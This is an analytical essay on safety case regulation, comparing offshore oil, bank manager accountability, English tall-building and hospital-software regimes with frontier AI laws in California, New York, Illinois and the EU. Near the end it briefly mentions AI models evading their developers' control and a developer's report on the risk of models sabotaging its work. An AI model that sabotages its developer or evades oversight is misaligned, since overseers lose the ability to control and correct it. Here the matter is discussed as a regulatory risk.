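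Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, had advised against a new manslaughter offence in 2019 because it didn't believe the offence would lead to more prosecutions. In 2005, New South Wales had created an offence of reckless conduct causing death at work, aimed at what the government called a small minority of rogues, and four years later nobody had been prosecuted under it. Manslaughter offences also apply only after a death, so they draw attention away from problems such as neglected repairs, where a positive duty can apply before anyone dies.

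Like the British figures, the fall in workplace deaths in New South Wales over the past 20 years is a poor test of what personal liability adds. Before the law changed in 2012, the state's courts could already hold directors liable for a company's breach unless the directors had exercised due diligence, so the change was smaller than it looks.

New Zealand has the clearest example of a positive duty being enforced against the head of a large organisation. In August 2020 a falling container killed Pala'amo Kalati, a stevedore at Ports of Auckland. The regulator, Maritime New Zealand, prosecuted both the company and its former chief executive, Tony Gibson, whom it charged with failing to exercise due diligence. A court convicted Gibson in November 2024, finding that he had not done enough to ensure that the port had effective exclusion zones around working cranes. In February 2025 it fined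 him NZ$130,000 and ordered him to pay NZ$60,000 in costs.

The port had safety rules and specialist staff, and Gibson was several levels of management away from the dock. In New Zealand his own conduct was the offence, whereas a British prosecutor would have had to attribute the company's offence to his neglect. The case shows that such convictions are possible without showing that they are likely, since it took more than four years and began with a death.

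The penalties are also modest for a well-paid executive. In *Corporate manslaughter and the accountability question*, Crawford and Peace note that the most serious breaches can bring a fine of up to $600,000 and five years in prison, but a convicted officer can go on running companies. They suggest a five-year disqualification as a stronger deterrent and doubt that a manslaughter offence would reduce harm.

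In 2025, however, the government announced plans to separate directors' responsibilities more clearly from those of managers, so that boards would concentrate on governance and leave the daily control of risk to others. It wanted to reduce directors' fear of liability. The plan is partly sensible, because a part-time director can't supervise crane operations. But the directors' most useful contribution may be to ask whether the crews follow the rules, and they could use a narrow definition of governance as an excuse not to ask.

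### Named managers in banks

British banking regulators dealt with the problem of large organisations by deciding in advance who is responsible for what. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, every senior manager of a bank has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can penalise the manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had acted reasonably, but dropped that requirement before it took effect.

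The TSB case resembles a safety failure more than a typical banking scandal. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers' records to a new computer system, which failed badly and left many customers unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' soundness, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that TSB obtained enough assurance that its main supplier was ready to run the system. Eni's partners and regulator had to make a similar judgement before the Goliat platform started up, but no named manager there was accountable for checking.

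With a statement of responsibilities, the regulator didn't have to search a large company for someone to hold to account. It also didn't have to meet the criminal standard of proof. An offshore version of the statement could name the executive responsible for each group of safety-critical equipment and record who took over when that person left, which would help with the management turnover that Eni blamed for some of its faults.

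It is less certain whether the regime has made banks behave better. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's own 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it had improved individual behaviour. This finding has the same weakness as the British surveys of boards, because firms were telling their regulator that its rules worked. Every bank came under the regime at once, so there were no banks outside it to compare them with. Penalties like Abarca's have also been rare.

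### How directors might protect themselves

Directors who fear personal liability may care more about improving records than equipment. Kingsley Napley advises companies to document their risk assessments, review them and make sure that staff apply them, which it says will best protect a company facing an allegation. The same document can prevent an accident and serve as a defence after one, but a director with little time may settle for having a defence. British offshore safety cases already run to hundreds of pages without this extra incentive to produce records.

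Executives in the Delaware study seem to have done more than produce paperwork, because injuries fell. The largest improvement came in companies that already had a risk management system and could start using it properly. The wording of the duty can also discourage paperwork for its own sake. Australian officers must verify that the company uses its safety resources and processes, so a file of unread audits is evidence for the prosecution, provided the court is willing to look beyond the paperwork.

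The objection that personal liability encourages concealment is harder to answer. A director can be punished more easily for a known fault than for one that nobody wrote down, and subordinates may learn what not to report. British courts don't accept deliberate ignorance as a defence to a charge of neglect, but a prosecutor has to discover it first. Hiding a fault needs to carry a heavier penalty than having one, and inspectors need other ways to learn of faults. In Norway, workers told the regulator about electrical faults at Goliat that Eni's own records obscured.

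Liability can also fall on the wrong person. After a 14-month-old child died at Fairytales Day Nursery in 2022, a nursery practitioner was jailed for three years and four months for manslaughter. The director and owner pleaded guilty to a safety offence and received a six-month suspended sentence and a disqualification, according to LexisNexis. The court may have been right, because the practitioner's offence was more serious. But prosecutors will usually find it easier to prove what one employee did on one day than what a board neglected over several years.

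Naming responsible managers in advance makes it harder to choose a scapegoat afterwards, provided those named have a budget and authority. Otherwise, a company could appoint a safety director with neither and let that person take the blame. If no one is named, responsibility can become diffuse, which research for ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, lists among the things boards get wrong.

Directors of small companies will probably remain easier to convict under any of these laws. The trade publication HSM reported that prosecutors were making more use of section 37, the British offence based on a director's neglect, but only against directors of small organisations. A positive duty and a written statement of responsibilities reduce the difference but don't remove it, because large companies will still have better lawyers. This is unfair, and it also makes the laws less effective for offshore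 safety, because the companies with the most dangerous installations employ the directors who are hardest to convict.

Insurance also weakens the incentive. Companies commonly buy policies that pay their directors' legal costs and civil damages. Suppose the director in the example has such a policy and would now pay only £100,000 to avoid a conviction. At a 1% yearly chance, the expected cost of conviction falls from £5,000 to £1,000. Adding the £600 from a possible accident brings the total to £1,600, which is less than the £4,800 bonus, so the director again gains by delaying.

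New Zealand and New South Wales forbid insurance against safety fines for this reason. Insurance cannot spare a director prison or disqualification, which in Britain can last up to 15 years, according to the British Safety Council's *Directors in the dock*. Shen and colleagues add that a lawsuit damages a manager's reputation and career even if it fails. A senior executive at a large oil company may fear never running another company more than any fine a court is likely to impose.

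## How much depends on the regulator's staff, money and expertise?

Prosecutors can't charge a director with neglecting a fault until somebody outside the company has found it. Under a safety case regime, finding faults falls mostly to the regulator, which must judge the operator's safety argument, check on site whether it is true, and force a change if it isn't. Regulators have failed at this before. The staff of the European official in Leveson's account couldn't assess the calculations they accepted, and the Norwegian regulator didn't look at Mongstad's pipes or check that Eni had met its conditions at Goliat.

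A weakness in any one of these abilities undermines the others. Let v be the yearly chance that inspectors look at a faulty piece of equipment, r the chance that they recognise the fault, and e the chance that they then penalise the operator. The yearly chance of a penalty is:

q = v × r × e

In the earlier example of a postponed repair, an operator with an optimistic estimate of the risk still made the repair when it faced a 5% chance of a £1 million fine. The chance would be 5% if v were 50%, r were 40% and e were 25%. Now suppose the regulator loses its specialists and r halves to 20%, while the law and the size of the fine stay the same. The chance of a fine drops to 2.5% and the expected fine to £25,000. Adding the expected accident loss of £200,000 gives £225,000, which is less than the £240,000 the operator saves by waiting, so delay pays again.

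*Summary Assessment*, the closing chapter of the National Academies' 2018 study, advises regulators to choose rules that fit their own capacity as well as the companies'. The committee inferred this from case studies. It also found a lack of systematic research on which rules work under which conditions, so nobody can yet say how many inspectors a safety case regime needs or how expert they must be.

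### From reading to inspecting

Reading safety cases leaves specialists less time to spend on platforms. When HSE revised the offshore regulations in 2005, it wanted to move a significant share of its effort from assessing documents to inspection and verification. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (HSE, 2020) concluded that HSE had succeeded. Its main evidence is a comparison of what the operator of a typical production platform would submit over 25 years.

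| Submission | 1992 Regulations | 2005 Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Design safety case | 1 | 0 |
| Operational safety case | 1 | 1 |
| Three-yearly updates | 6 | 0 |
| Material changes | 4 | 4 |
| Combined operations with another installation | 3 | 0 |
| Dismantling | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **16** | **6** |

The numbers of material changes and combined operations are assumptions. The table also overstates the saving, because some of the work continued in other forms. Operators now send a design notification instead of a design safety case, and a summary of a thorough review every five years instead of an update every three years.

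HSE reported that the change had freed significant resources for inspection, but it gave no figures for staff hours or inspections before and after 2006. It said only that more inspection "could thus be argued" to improve safety. HSE reasonably chose a light-touch review, because by 2020 the 2005 Regulations covered only inland waters such as estuaries, where nobody was producing oil or gas. More time on platforms might help explain the fall in leaks from the mid-2000s, although the fall began before the new regulations took effect. Nobody can test this without the figures for staff hours.

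### Verifiers chosen by the operator

HSE can inspect only a sample of equipment, so the regime also relies on independent verifiers. Potter and Holroyd trace this arrangement to the loss of the drilling rig Sea Gem in the 1960s (*Offshore critical barrier identification; management of their continuing suitability and their verification*, 2017). From 1971 the government appointed six "certifying authorities" to judge whether installations were fit for use. Operators chose and paid them, but the Department of Energy audited their work.

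Certification missed some serious problems. One floating rig was operating without a system to detect cracks running right through its critical structural members, although its designers had advised the owner about it. After Piper Alpha, the government replaced certification with verification, which made the operator responsible for ensuring its verifier was competent. The four firms that now do most of the verification on operating installations were all certifying authorities under the old system.

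This arrangement gives HSE many more people to check equipment than it could employ itself. But a verifier who depends on the operator for future work has a reason not to challenge it, and with four main firms there are few alternatives. Potter and Holroyd, who worked for HSE and its laboratory, were more concerned about what verifiers checked. They wanted a "line of sight" from each major hazard in the safety case, through the equipment that controls it, to the verifier's checks, but found that verifiers didn't always have one. A verifier may confirm that every item on a list works without noticing that the list omits something that particular platform needs.

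They illustrate the danger with Interocean 2, a drilling rig that sank under tow around the time of Piper Alpha. Its owner had assessed its stability on the generic assumption that a ship might hit it. Instead, the towline failed, cargo shifted and tore vents off the deck, and water entered a very large space in the middle of the rig.

To find such gaps, HSE tried having a team of specialists in different subjects read a platform's safety case, verification scheme and verifier's reports. The team typically met twice and chose two or three serious weaknesses for an inspector to pursue with the verifier and the operator, onshore and offshore. Potter and Holroyd say the method consistently improved understanding and reduced risk, but they give no numbers. It also requires the specialists a regulator finds hardest to recruit, so verification reduces the regulator's need for inspectors more than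 its need for experts.

### Charging for inspectors' time

HSE charges offshore operators for the time its staff spend assessing safety cases and inspecting installations. This protects HSE's budget from some political pressure. It also means that an operator pays more if it submits a muddled case or needs repeated visits.

The charges are probably too small to deter anyone. At an invented rate of £250 an hour, 200 hours of specialists' time would cost an operator £50,000, about a fifth of what it saved each year by postponing the repair in the example. England's new Building Safety Regulator, which oversees tall blocks of flats, charges only £302 to apply for a safety certificate, up from £288, according to its *Preparing a building assessment certificate application* (2025), although it also bills for assessors' time. Charges mainly pay for expertise, and they can't create experts where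 there is a shortage.

### The American objection

Critics in the United States doubted that their agencies could run a safety case regime. The debate began after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers. HSE reports that a British panel under Professor Geoffrey Maitland compared the two countries and was reassured that the British regime already had key features the American one lacked. The European Union then based its offshore directive largely on the British rules. The American offshore regulator instead required operators to run safety management programmes, but not to submit a safety case for its acceptance.

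The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but can't make rules, became the leading American advocate of safety cases. In August 2012 a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and the resulting fire sent smoke over nearby towns. About 15,000 people sought medical treatment. The board's staff proposed that California adopt a safety case regime for refineries, under which companies would have to show a well-qualified regulator that they had reduced their risks as far as practicable.

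Critics replied that American agencies lacked the staff and expertise to judge such cases. California had only a few inspectors specialising in chemical process safety. An agency that small might accept whatever companies sent it, and the companies could then cite its approval after an accident. A specific rule, such as a fixed interval for inspecting a pipe, is easier for a small agency to enforce. The board was divided, and in early 2014 it put off a decision. California later adopted stricter refinery rules that require more analysis of hazards such as corrosion, but not a formal safety case.

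The critics had a good reason to delay safety cases, but not to rule them out permanently. Britain didn't have a ready-made regulator either, but HSE had assessed the safety cases for existing installations within five years of taking over offshore safety. California began charging refineries to pay for more inspectors, so staff numbers are partly a political choice.

American regulators might still find the job harder than HSE does. The National Academies note that offshore workers in Britain and Norway have formal roles in developing and applying safety rules, while those in the United States are not unionised. An agency without informants like the workers at Goliat would need more inspectors to learn the same things.

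### Tall buildings in England

England recently introduced a demanding regime while it was still setting up the regulator, which is what the American critics warned against. The Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017, and Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022. The Act created the Building Safety Regulator, at first within HSE, and covers residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high.

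Each occupied building must have a "principal accountable person", who has to assess the risks of fire spread and structural failure, take all reasonable steps to control them, and write a safety case report. Despite the name, this is often an organisation, such as a council, a housing association or a company run by the residents. A public register therefore shows who is responsible for a building, but not necessarily which director would be held accountable for a failure.

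When the Building Safety Regulator calls in a building, the accountable person must apply for a building assessment certificate. The regulator told Parliament that by 29 August 2025 it had assessed 346 applications and refused 268, or 77%. Some applicants hadn't assessed the risks properly, and a few hadn't considered structural failure at all. In some cases the regulator found defects so serious that several agencies had to intervene.

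HSE refused no offshore safety cases, but operators there answered its objections before the final decision, so comparing refusal rates can exaggerate how much worse landlords are than oil companies. A landlord that fails its assessment gets a list of actions to complete before reassessment, and people go on living in the building. The regulator also began with the tallest buildings and those with known dangers such as combustible cladding, so the refusal rate among all tall buildings may be lower.

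The refusals continued in 2026, at 66% of applications. Propertymark's *Higher-risk building reforms aim to make safety processes more proportionate* (2026) explains that applicants often showed that they had procedures but not that those procedures controlled the risks. Critics of offshore safety cases complain about the same box-ticking, but here a regulator noticed it and refused the applications.

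The Building Safety Regulator has been slow to assess buildings. In August 2025 it had 13,075 on its register and aimed to assess them all in five years, or about 2,600 a year. It completed 346 assessments in its first eight months of decisions, and at that pace the job would take 25 years. Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator rejects nearly 75% of cases in early figures* reports that it had completed only 170 by 2 July, so it was speeding up, but even the summer's pace implied about 12 years. Inside Housing's *BSR changing approach to building assessment certificates after two-thirds refused* reports that by July 2026 assessments were taking twice as long as expected, and the regulator said it would call in new buildings only when necessary. It plans to choose buildings according to risk and to give volunteers more time and help, but the legal duties still apply to every building.

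The regulator must also approve the plans before most building work on a tall block can start, and this separate process caused more public anger. Its targets were 12 weeks for new buildings and 8 for work on existing ones, according to RIBA's *What does a ‘fast track process’ look like for architects* (2025). In the 12 weeks to August 2025, the median time for new buildings was 43 weeks, and the regulator approved only 39% of applications, according to Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026).

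Some of those delays held up safety work. Apps (2025), in *Why are hundreds of existing buildings stuck waiting for approval*, counted 869 existing buildings in the queue in October 2025, 271 of which needed work on their external cladding. Residents of one block, Skyline Chambers, had to leave in October 2023 over fire safety defects. The owner got permission to start repairs almost two years later, after difficulties finding professionals to assess the application. One consultant told Apps that if the process was slowing such repairs, the regulator was making people less safe. The regulator had also received about five times as many applications as expected in the higher-risk category of work, partly because the rules put fairly minor jobs there, according to Mondaq's *Works to existing HRBs re-categorising risk*.

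The government promised the Building Safety Regulator 100 more staff in 2025 and moved it out of HSE on 27 January 2026. Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026) notes that the move gave the regulator no new powers. By July 2026, 152 of the regulator's own staff and 493 outside specialists were working on applications, including 125 structural engineers, according to its *Building control approval application data July 2026* (2026).

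The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) gives the latest figures, for the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026. The regulator approved 95% of applications for new buildings, with a median time of 20 weeks, and 93% of applications to repair the outsides of existing buildings, with a median of 32 weeks. It still misses its targets, but by much less than before. Extra specialists probably helped, although applicants had also learned what the regulator wanted and it had changed its procedures. The rise in the approval rate from 39% to 95% could also mean that assessors became less strict. The regulator has promised to publish enforcement data, which might help show whether they did.

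The evidence that scrutiny changed designs is somewhat better. Since August 2021, HSE has advised councils on fire safety when developers apply for planning permission for tall residential buildings. It objected to 57% of applications in 2022, 35% in 2023 and 17% in 2024. The regulator attributes the fall partly to developers thinking about fire earlier and partly to new guidance that such buildings should have a second staircase. The staircase is a specific requirement, so the goal-based regime can't explain the whole fall.

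During final checks on a newly finished building, before anyone moved in, a fire engineer from the London Fire Brigade found multiple failures in the fire safety systems. The regulator withheld approval until the developer fixed them. This worked because the regulator had an expert on site and the power to keep the building empty.

### Hospital software in England

Hospital software is close to an example of a safety case regime without outside checks, because no national body routinely monitors whether the safety cases exist. Two national standards require them. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, which must assess how its product could harm patients. DCB0160 applies to each health organisation that uses the product, because software that is safe in one hospital may be dangerous in another with different procedures. Under both standards, a clinical safety officer, who is a clinician trained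 in digital safety, oversees the work.

For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests in early 2025 to 239 National Health Service (NHS) organisations in England, asking about the digital systems they used and the safety cases they held. The organisations were hospital and ambulance trusts and the boards that plan local care. Of these, 204 replied, and 178 reported 14,747 systems in use. The researchers counted a product once for every organisation that used it, because each organisation needs its own DCB0160 safety case for the product. Fewer organisations could say which safety cases they held, so the results below cover between about 8,500 and 9,300 systems.

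| Documented safety cases | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and user's | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| User's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations answered only some of the questions.)

Someone may have assessed the risk even where the document is missing. One organisation wrote that suppliers should provide the manufacturer's safety case by default, but that it didn't record which ones had been provided. Many systems are also older than the standards. But the true gap could be wider, because some organisations had no central register of their software and others used a narrow definition that left systems out. Oskrochi and colleagues didn't judge the quality of the existing safety cases, some of which may be lightly edited templates. Two of the four researchers sell clinical safety services and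 could benefit from alarm about the results, but the counts came from the NHS organisations.

Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust (2026) reported similar results in a more recent reply to the same kind of request. About 135 of its systems needed safety documents, and 11 had both safety cases.

Lack of staff is part of the explanation. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* summarises a follow-up study by the same researchers, which found that hospital trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers on average. The average trust in the first study had 107 systems. At 220 working days a year, that leaves 1.3 × 220 ÷ 107, or about 2.7 days, for each system. This is probably an overestimate, because the officers usually do the work on top of other duties. They typically qualify after only 9 to 12 hours of training, though they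 may have to challenge senior managers who want to start using a product.

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* also explains that organisations are legally required only to "have regard to" the current versions. Oskrochi and colleagues overstate this duty when they describe compliance as a legal requirement. Parliament has since created powers to make such standards binding, including on software suppliers, and future versions will probably be issued under those powers. Participants in NHS England's focus groups supported mandatory standards and consistently said the current ways of ensuring compliance were insufficient. NHS England's public consultation closed on 11 September 2026.

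Still, 13 organisations reported both safety cases for every system they used, and the largest of these had 50 systems. Some organisations evidently do the work without an inspector, as some oil companies would. But the rest have had plenty of time to do the same, since the standards have existed in some form since 2009.

### What the two regimes had and lacked

| | Tall buildings | Hospital software |
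|---|---|---|
| Who makes the safety case | The principal accountable person | The manufacturer and each organisation that uses the product |
| Who reviews it | An outside regulator with specialists | The organisation's own clinical safety officer |
| What happens if it is poor or missing | Refusal and a list of actions | Usually nothing |
| What outsiders can see | A public register of buildings | No national register of systems |
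| Main result | 23% of applications approved by August 2025 | 17.3% of systems with both safety cases |

The two percentages measure different things. The building regulator assessed whether each application was good enough. The hospital study recorded only whether documents existed, so probably less than 17% of the software has a safety case that would pass a similar review.

In both regimes, requiring a safety case was not enough to make most organisations produce an adequate one. Naming accountable persons didn't change this, although it gave the building regulator someone to notify when it refused a safety case. Outside review revealed the failures in buildings within months. Nobody was checking in hospitals, so the failures there stayed largely hidden until four researchers sent out letters. But if a regulator that must approve work before it starts has too few staff, people can be left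 in dangerous buildings while the owners wait for permission to repair them, a delay that hospitals didn't face.

Comparing hospitals with landlords can't show that the regulator caused the difference between them. Hospitals were often dealing with software they had bought years earlier, while many landlords were volunteers with no safety staff. Large oil companies employ far more engineers than either, so under weak supervision they may write better safety cases, or just more persuasive ones. The figures for hospitals and landlords count documents and decisions, not fires or injured patients, so they don't measure safety directly. If NHS England makes its standards binding, repeating the survey may be a better test because it would compare the same organisations before and after enforcement began. Even then, a rise in safety cases could mean only that hospitals had become better at paperwork.

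## What must AI developers show today, and who checks it?

The largest AI developers now have to write down how they control the risk of a catastrophe, much as oil companies do. But neither the European Union nor any of the three American states with such laws requires an authority to accept the document before a model goes into use. In this respect, AI developers are more like English hospitals, where nobody routinely checked software safety cases, than North Sea operators.

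The American laws come from California, New York and Illinois and share much of their wording. They apply to a "frontier model", a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. All three laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

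### California

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the first of these laws, which has been in force since January 2026. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which is its policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does if they have, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The law lets the developer choose the thresholds and safeguards. In the American classification of safety rules, this is a macro-means rule, like a safety case regime.

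When a large developer releases a new frontier model, SB 53 also requires it to publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The framework and the report together contain much of what a safety case would. But the law doesn't require the developer to argue that the results show the model is safe enough, which is harder than summarising them.

Under SB 53, a developer that departs from its own framework breaks the law, just as an oil company does if it stops following its safety case. Turning a voluntary promise into a legal duty is the strongest part of the law, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less, as it does oil companies. A developer can also change its framework without anyone's agreement, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, whereas an oil company must get its regulator to accept any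 material change.

The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It must review developers' reports of serious incidents. SB 53 does not require the office to read a framework, judge a risk summary or visit a developer.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a breach, and the penalty can't exceed $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require any individual to sign the framework and sets no penalty for directors. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the concessions made during SB 53's passage included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million and making assessments of internally used models confidential. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required an outside auditor and a statement of compliance to the Attorney General, signed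 by the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

### New York

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeats most of the duties in California's law but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement.

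Filing the disclosure statement only registers the company. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and three people the state can contact. It doesn't have to contain anything about safety, and the state doesn't approve it. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), or $365,000 for a full year.

New York is doing more than California to create a regulator that could understand what developers publish. A new office within its Department of Financial Services, DIGIT, will run the scheme, and large developers will share its costs. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that the governor announced the office's first full-time employee in September 2026 and that more will follow. The department's existing technology specialists were already working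 on the law. A research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, will help DIGIT review frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) adds that the Attorney General set up an AI enforcement unit in November.

DIGIT will still have no power to reject a framework it considers weak. But it can make rules requiring developers to send it more information, so it could at least learn enough to criticise them in public.

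The final law also dropped two duties that would have brought it closer to a safety case regime. One was to name senior staff responsible for compliance, which Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists among the requirements. The other was to hire an independent auditor every year, which Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes.

### Illinois

Illinois restored the audit in a law its governor signed on 6 July 2026, even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state House passed it by 110 votes to none and the state Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Registration starts in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties in January 2028.

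The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a competent third party each year to audit its compliance. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the law's requirements. Since the law requires developers to follow their frameworks, the auditor should be able to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised. But the auditor doesn't have to decide whether those tests were good enough or whether the model is safe.

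The arrangement resembles offshore verification and has the same main weakness. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may want the work again next year. Illinois reduces this conflict by forbidding either party to have a financial interest in the other and banning payment that depends on the result. But the developer may restrict note-taking and make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises. The developer sends the state only a redacted copy of the report, and the state can't demand anything the developer lawfully redacted.

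The audit report must assess whether the developer has named senior people to implement its controls and given them enough power. The lead auditor must sign the report, but no one at the developer has to certify anything.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models, because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must tell the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and assess and reduce its risks. This notice is a little like the design notification for a new offshore platform.

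A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it must write a safety framework and, normally before releasing each model, give the Commission's AI Office a report justifying why the model's risks are acceptable. This report is the closest equivalent to a safety case in any of the four regimes. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation in most cases. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it can show its compliance another way.

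A developer can release a model before the AI Office has accepted its report, but the Office can act afterwards. Until 2 August 2026 it could only engage with developers informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Since then the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and require developers to reduce risks. The Act also lets it restrict or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These fines fall on the company, not its directors.

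The Commission has strong regulatory powers, but it is too early to know how it will use them. The AI Office plans a "constructive dialogue" with developers, according to an official quoted by Tech Policy Press. Norway's offshore regulator also preferred dialogue, and that approach left dangerous faults on the Goliat oil platform unrepaired for years.

### The steps that are missing

| Step | British offshore oil and gas | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
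|---|---|---|---|
| Safety document | A safety case for each installation | A framework for the company and a summary report on each new model | Under the code, a framework and a report justifying each model's risks |
| Notice before the system is built | Design notification, with comments from the authority | Registration in New York and Illinois, with nothing about safety | Notice that an advanced model is in development |
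| Acceptance before operation | Required | None | None |
| Duty to follow the document | Yes | Yes | Yes, for those who sign the code |
| Independent check | Verifier chosen by the operator | Annual audit in Illinois from 2028 | Outside evaluation in most cases, under the code |
| Government inspection | Inspectors visit installations | None required | The Commission can examine documents and models |
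| Power to stop operation | Yes | None in these laws | Yes |
| Highest penalty in the AI laws | – | $1 million; $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| Directors | Liable if the company's offence is due to their neglect | No penalty | No penalty |

The lack of a requirement for regulators to accept a developer's framework matters most when the framework is weak. HSE never refused an existing platform's safety case, but its power to refuse helped it get mooring lines replaced and lifeboat routes shielded. An American official who thinks a developer's safeguards are inadequate has no similar power, because the developer doesn't need the official's approval. If the developer has followed its framework and told the truth about it, the official may have no breach to act on.

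Inspection matters even when the framework is sound. In many of the worst offshore failings, crews did not follow written procedures. The European power to examine a model is valuable but doesn't fully replace a site visit, because some dangers come from the way a developer tests or runs a model. An evaluator could study the model for weeks without learning that the developer's monitoring staff ignore their alerts.

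Another problem is that the American laws tie the transparency report to deployment, which they define as making a model available to a third party. A developer can therefore run a powerful model internally for months before it has to publish the report. A platform operator needs its safety case accepted before oil and gas start to flow, which is when the danger begins. A model can do harm as soon as the developer connects it to tools and lets it act, which can happen before the report is due.

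The American laws may also not cover some leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If he counts operations as the statutes do, those models aren't legally "frontier models", and Anthropic doesn't have to produce transparency reports on them. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition.

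Politicians have already proposed ways to fill some of these gaps. A federal bill, outlined in *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), would require the largest developers to use outside verifiers licensed by the government. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published its own recommendations in November.

### What a $1 million penalty means

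New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the annual revenue of a developer just above the $500 million threshold for counting as large. A developer of that size takes in $1 million in about 17.5 hours, while one with annual revenue of $50 billion takes about ten and a half minutes.

| Maximum penalty | Share of revenue of 500 million | Share of revenue of 50 billion |
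|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation ($1 million) | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| New York, later violation ($3 million) | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| European Union (€15 million or 3%) | 3% | 3% |

Suppose that delaying a release for a week to finish the safety tests in its framework would cost the larger developer $20 million. A $1 million penalty wouldn't make the delay worthwhile even if the developer were certain to be caught. The maximum European fine would be about €1.5 billion, so, treating a euro as a dollar, about a 1.3% chance of paying it would be enough to make the delay worthwhile. Actual fines may be far below the maximum.

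The American penalties could add up. California's limit applies to each violation, and SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so the Attorney General might treat every skipped test as a separate one. The same failure could also break the law in all three states. But even 20 violations at $1 million each would only match the cost of the week's delay, and only if the developer expected to be caught every time.

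California has no inspectors to catch violations by AI developers, so detection depends mostly on journalists, outside researchers and the developers' own staff. SB 53's new protection for employees who report catastrophic dangers covers only those whose job involves assessing or managing serious incidents, and the legislature removed contractors from it. At Goliat, it was ordinary workers on the platform who warned the Norwegian regulator.

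### Safety cases that developers have published

Developers had begun to borrow the idea of a safety case before these laws took effect. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came closest to the offshore meaning. Its September 2025 version included an acceptance step, carried out by a governance body within the company. That body had to judge a model's safety case adequate before general release if the model had reached a "critical capability level", at which it might cause severe harm without safeguards.

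OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 set out a similar process under other names. Staff wrote one report on what a model could do and another on its safeguards. An internal advisory group reviewed both and made a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decided. Those leaders were also responsible for the company's commercial success. Under a safety case regime, they would have had to persuade someone without a stake in the release.

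In October 2025, Anthropic published a fuller argument in a pilot report on the risk that its models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, might contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging the company's work or otherwise acting against its wishes. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and broadly agreed with the conclusion. Anthropic went further than the offshore rules require by inviting outsiders to criticise its report in public, which few oil companies do with their safety cases.

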